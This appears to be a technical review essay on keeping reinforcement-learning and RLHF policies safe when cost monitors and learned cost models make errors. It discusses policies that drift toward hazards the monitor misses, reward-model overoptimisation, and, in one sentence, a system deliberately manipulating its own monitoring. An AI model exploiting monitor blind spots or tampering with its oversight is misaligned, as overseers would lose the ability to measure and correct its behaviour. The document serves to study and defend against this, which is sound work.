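With a multiplier of 10, a collision carries an expected penalty of 9.5 and a spill carries one of 3. A shortcut that earns 5 extra points of reward is therefore worth taking if it causes a spill, but not if it causes a collision. Training removes the collisions and keeps the spills. If hazard B ends up as 90% of violations, the detection rate drops to

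$$0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.30=36.5\%.$$

Suppose the budget holds measured violations at 1 per 1,000 episodes throughout. True violations then rise from $1/0.885=1.13$ per 1,000 to $1/0.365=2.74$. Spills alone rise from 0.11 to 2.47 per 1,000, about 22 times as many, even though the monitor and the measured rate stay the same.

Designers can bound the true violation rate if they know the monitor's lowest detection rate for any hazard. If that rate is 30% and the budget allows 1 detected violation per 1,000, true violations can't exceed $1/0.30=3.33$ per 1,000, whatever the mix of hazards. If the monitor never detects some hazard, the budget sets no upper limit on true violations.

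A correction based on average error rates doesn't solve this problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to convert a limit $\alpha$ on the true failure rate into a limit $\alpha'$ on the measured one:

$$\alpha'=f+(t-f)\,\alpha ,$$

where $t$ is the share of failures that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. With $t=0.885$, $f=0.02$ and a true limit of 1%, the measured limit is 2.87%. This would make the delivery robot's impossible budget achievable. But if training then lowers $t$ to 0.365, a policy that exactly meets the measured limit has a true violation rate of 2.5%.

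### Noise, blind spots, drift and exploitation

Random noise has no consistent direction, so more data can reduce its effect on an average. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) study a system that doesn't know its constraint values or safety limits and receives noisy readings of both that are correct on average. They prove that total violations over $T$ episodes grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average violation per episode shrinks about tenfold when training runs a hundred times as long. The result doesn't cover readings that are consistently too low.

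A labeller who never notices a certain hazard makes this kind of consistent error, and more labels from the same person won't reveal the hazard. RLSF's guarantee that the true cost can't exceed the learned cost also fails in this case.

Drift occurs when the policy changes and the old error rates stop applying. In Han's experiments, the scorer overestimated refusals by between 0.14 and 0.18 in every quarter of a training run, so one correction would have worked throughout. Its error on harm did change. It underestimated the harm rate by 0.24 early in training, but its average error over the whole run was only 0.02, so a developer who checked only the average would have concluded that the harm score was accurate.

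Exploitation is a shift towards behaviour whose cost the monitor underestimates. It can happen without intention, as with the spilled drinks. Drift can make errors better or worse, but exploitation makes them worse because missed violations are not penalised. Exploitation could also be deliberate, and a system that can affect its own monitoring could make any error rate measured in advance meaningless.

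### Overoptimisation of learned rewards

Researchers first measured this effect systematically with rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against those. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a policy's gold reward rose roughly with the square root of its Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point, then fell as the divergence grew further. This divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved.

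Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy can safely move, given the amount of training data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

$K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so raising $K$ above 8.7 can't increase the greatest possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm only to 11.0 and the greatest possible gain by 12%. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences and much smaller models learned from them. The predicted relationship explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

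More optimisation doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work that found several patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. It also notes that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless when a program picks the best of several answers, because the answers keep the same order.

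A constant error in a cost model can make a policy appear to satisfy a constraint it violates. If the model scores every answer 3 points too low, an average true cost of 2 is measured as −1, which is within a budget of 0.

### Learned costs tested under a constraint

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* gives some of the most direct evidence on this problem. It compares the true costs of policies trained on learned costs with those of policies trained on the simulator's exact cost. The standard learned cost uses the rankings and safety labels of Safe RLHF, adapted for robots. The table shows average true costs over five training runs on three navigation tasks.

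| Task | Limit | Exact cost | Standard learned cost | RLSF | Modified learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

With the standard learned cost, the agent exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. Little of this comes from the Lagrangian method, since with the exact cost the agent exceeded the limit by at most 3.5%. RLSF erred in the opposite direction. It stayed far below the limit, but its reward on Goal was 5.78, compared with 23.50 for the exact cost, and its reward on Button was negative.

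The paper attributes the overshoot to rare, very costly episodes. A robot that hits one obstacle often gets stuck among others, so a few episodes account for much of the total cost. Suppose 95 episodes are each 10 points below the limit and 5 are each 280 above it. The average is 4.5 points above the limit. If the cost model estimates those 5 episodes at only 40 above the limit, the average becomes 7.5 below it. The unsafe policy then passes, even though the model ranks every episode correctly and correctly labels each one as above or below the limit.

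The modified method adds a margin, called a dead zone, that requires the cost model to score unsafe episodes well above zero instead of just above it. With a dead zone of 1, the policies stayed within all three limits. A dead zone of 2 made them too cautious, so the margin needs tuning. The method also assumes error-free labels, and the margin would not help with a hazard that labellers mark as safe.

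### The high-confidence guarantee of HC-RLHF

A cost measured on a limited number of answers can also be low by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this problem with HC-RLHF, a version of Safe RLHF that ends with a statistical test:

1. The developers divide their prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. They train the language model to be helpful under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit.
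3. The trained model answers the safety-test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The program calculates an upper confidence bound on the expected cost. It returns the model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

With a limit of zero, the test in the last step is

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le 0,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of $n$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ sets the level of confidence. For 90% confidence and a large test, $t$ is about 1.28. With 4,000 answers and a standard deviation of 10, the added margin is 0.20. A model with an average cost of −0.5 passes, and one with an average of −0.1 fails.

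The pessimistic constraint used during training is much stricter than the final test. Its margin allows for small training batches and repeated adjustments to the model, both of which can make the cost look lower than it is. With the paper's settings and batches of 128 answers, the margin would be about half a standard deviation. The constraint would require an average cost below about −5, while the final test requires only −0.2. The larger margin makes the trained model more likely to pass the test.

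Under the theorem, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit, though developers can choose a value other than 10%. In 30 trials with a small model, every candidate passed, and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of held-out data. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the theorem's 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

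In a separate comparison with one training run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29. This evidence is modest, but it is useful because GPT-4o-mini was not part of the training.

However, the theorem's guarantee applies to the expected output of the learned cost model, and the 30 trials used the same output to decide whether a model was safe. If the cost model wrongly gives some kind of dangerous answer a score of −6, testing more prompts only makes the developers more confident in an incorrect estimate. And because this cost model learns from rankings alone, a constant shift in its scores could make a failing model pass.

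The bound covers an average, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. The paper also assumes that users send the same mixture of prompts as in the test. The guarantee weakens as developers submit more candidates to the same test. If ten models are just over the limit and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

### An audit of true harm

To connect the learned cost to actual harm, people have to check what the policy did. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 randomly chosen episodes from the finished policy and find no violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting the chance to 5% gives

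$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.3\% .$$

The auditors can then report a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. For a bound of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

The result can also support a budget for average cost. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, a violation rate of 0.3% contributes at most 3 to the average true cost, well within Safety Gym's budget of 25. A language model's cost has no fixed maximum, so limiting the number of harmful answers doesn't limit their average cost.

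Auditors have to sample episodes at random from everything the policy does. If they review only the episodes the monitor flagged, they can count false alarms but cannot find missed violations. The policy also has to stay unchanged, because further training could shift violations to a different hazard.

The bound assumes that the auditors are right. If they notice only 70% of violations, the bound rises to 0.43%, and at 30% it rises to 1%. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a similar test to select safe recordings from an existing dataset. The labels in its experiments come from the simulator's own cost function, a deliberate choice to exclude mistakes by human labellers.

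In Han's human check of 200 answers, the main judge made errors in both directions. With the sample weighted to represent all the answers, the judge rated 9.9% harmful and the annotator rated 11.2% harmful. The judge missed harmful answers making up about 3.2% of the total and wrongly flagged another 1.9%, so the two errors partly cancelled.

Auditors can save time by combining a small number of human labels with many labels from an automated judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) measure the judge's errors on cases that have both kinds of label, then use that measurement to correct its overall count. Feng and colleagues do the same in a formal test that also allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

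Adding a judge's labels to human labels helps only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose developers want to show that fewer than 5% of answers are harmful. They have 1,000 human labels, 50 of them "harmful", and 10,000 labels from a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the formula by Feng and colleagues certifies a model only if its estimated harm rate is below 3.5%. If the judge wrongly flags only 1%, the threshold rises to 4.2%. A simple test on the human labels alone has a threshold of about 3.9%. The less accurate judge therefore makes the test weaker than using no judge, despite the 10,000 extra labels.

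### Tighter budgets

A stricter limit works if designers know how large the errors can be. In the two-hazard example, limiting measured violations to 0.3 per 1,000 episodes would keep true violations at or below 1 per 1,000, whatever the mixture of hazards. But a stricter limit does nothing about a hazard the monitor never detects, and it makes false alarms a bigger problem.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tested stricter limits by training the standard learned cost on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than with the dead zone. The paper also points out that when people only label episodes as safe or unsafe, designers may not have a numerical limit to tighten.

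Even an exact cost signal can lead to violations if the network that predicts future cost makes predictions that are too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tested a simple correction, adding a constant to the estimated cost. Violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3, so a larger margin isn't always safer.

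A designer can also limit the chance of a very costly episode instead of the average. Counting such episodes is unreliable when they are rare, because 1,000 episodes with a true rate of 0.1% contain only one on average. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore use the average cost $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s$. An episode exceeds the limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if

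$$\mu+s\sqrt{\tfrac1\varepsilon-1}\le\ell .$$

The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the cost distribution. With a limit of 25, a standard deviation of 5 and a permitted 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the average cost has to stay below 3.2. If costs followed a bell curve, the average could be as high as 16.8. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that this caution leaves fewer policies to choose from, although theirs was the only method to meet the limit reliably in all three environments tested. The formula still uses the measured cost, so missed violations can lower both the average and the standard deviation.

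Pflueger and Everett's reversibility check shows how much a strict safety margin can increase false alarms. Their program counts a state as safe only if a simulated robot can return close enough to its previous position. Compared with the true safety function, a strict tolerance produced 264,064 false alarms in at most 3 million checks. That is nearly 9%, which would make any budget of a few per cent impossible to meet. Doubling the tolerance reduced the false alarms to 27,974. Neither setting missed a violation, but Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance makes missed violations more likely.

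### Ensembles and fresh labels

An ensemble is a group of cost models that score the same behaviour. Designers can use the highest predicted cost, or add a penalty when the predictions differ. If five models each miss 10% of violations independently, all five will miss only one violation in 100,000. But if each also flags 2% of safe episodes independently, and one flag is enough to count an episode as a violation, the ensemble will flag 9.6% of safe episodes.

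The weak point is the assumption that the networks' errors are independent. Five networks trained on labels from people who overlooked spilled drinks will probably all miss them too, just as a faulty thermometer would have caused errors in all of the cooling system's networks. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic estimates reduced overoptimisation of rewards, so the method can help with errors that differ between models.

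Fresh labels deal with drift more directly. During training, the method with the dead zone collects labels for a small batch of new episodes and adjusts the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. Without them, the true cost exceeded the limit on both tasks, at 22.70 instead of 18.50 on Goal, where the limit was 20, and 37.48 instead of 34.86 on Push, where the limit was 35.

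Han took the labels for the correction from throughout an earlier training run, not just from the starting model, because the model's answers changed during training. In another run, the corrected estimates stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates from the twentieth update onwards. Simpler remedies worked less well. In single runs, 7.1% of answers were harmful with the correction, compared with 9.0% when Han dropped the refusal budget instead of using the correction, and 9.5% when Han loosened the budget instead.

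Relabelling has limits too. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less. New labels also become less informative as the policy improves and violations become rarer. If 0.1% of episodes violate the constraint, a random batch of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no violations. Developers can search for violations, as in Safe RLHF, but they then need a separate random sample to estimate how often violations occur.

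### Independent evaluation

A second judge can reveal a problem with the cost signal if it makes different mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues had two judges assess answers chosen with different penalties on cost. A higher penalty made the answers much less harmful according to the Beaver reward and cost models, but made hardly any difference according to GPT-4o-mini.

Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was the less suitable judge for this purpose. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. This is plausible, but the Beaver judges and the cost model that selected the answers were all trained on preference data collected by the same project, so they may make the same mistakes. Human ratings of the same answers would help show which judge was right.

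In Han's study, the same judge supplied the labels for correcting the scorer and measured harm in the finished models. As a check, Han repeated the correction with labels from a different language model. The share of harmful answers was 6.6%, compared with 6.1% for the original labels, so the improvement didn't depend on using the same judge twice.

An evaluation signal also stops being independent if developers use it to choose what to deploy. If they train 50 versions of a policy and keep the one the second judge rates safest, they have optimised against that judge as well, and its score for the chosen version will probably be too favourable. A new random sample, checked by people who played no part in the choice, would give a fairer estimate.
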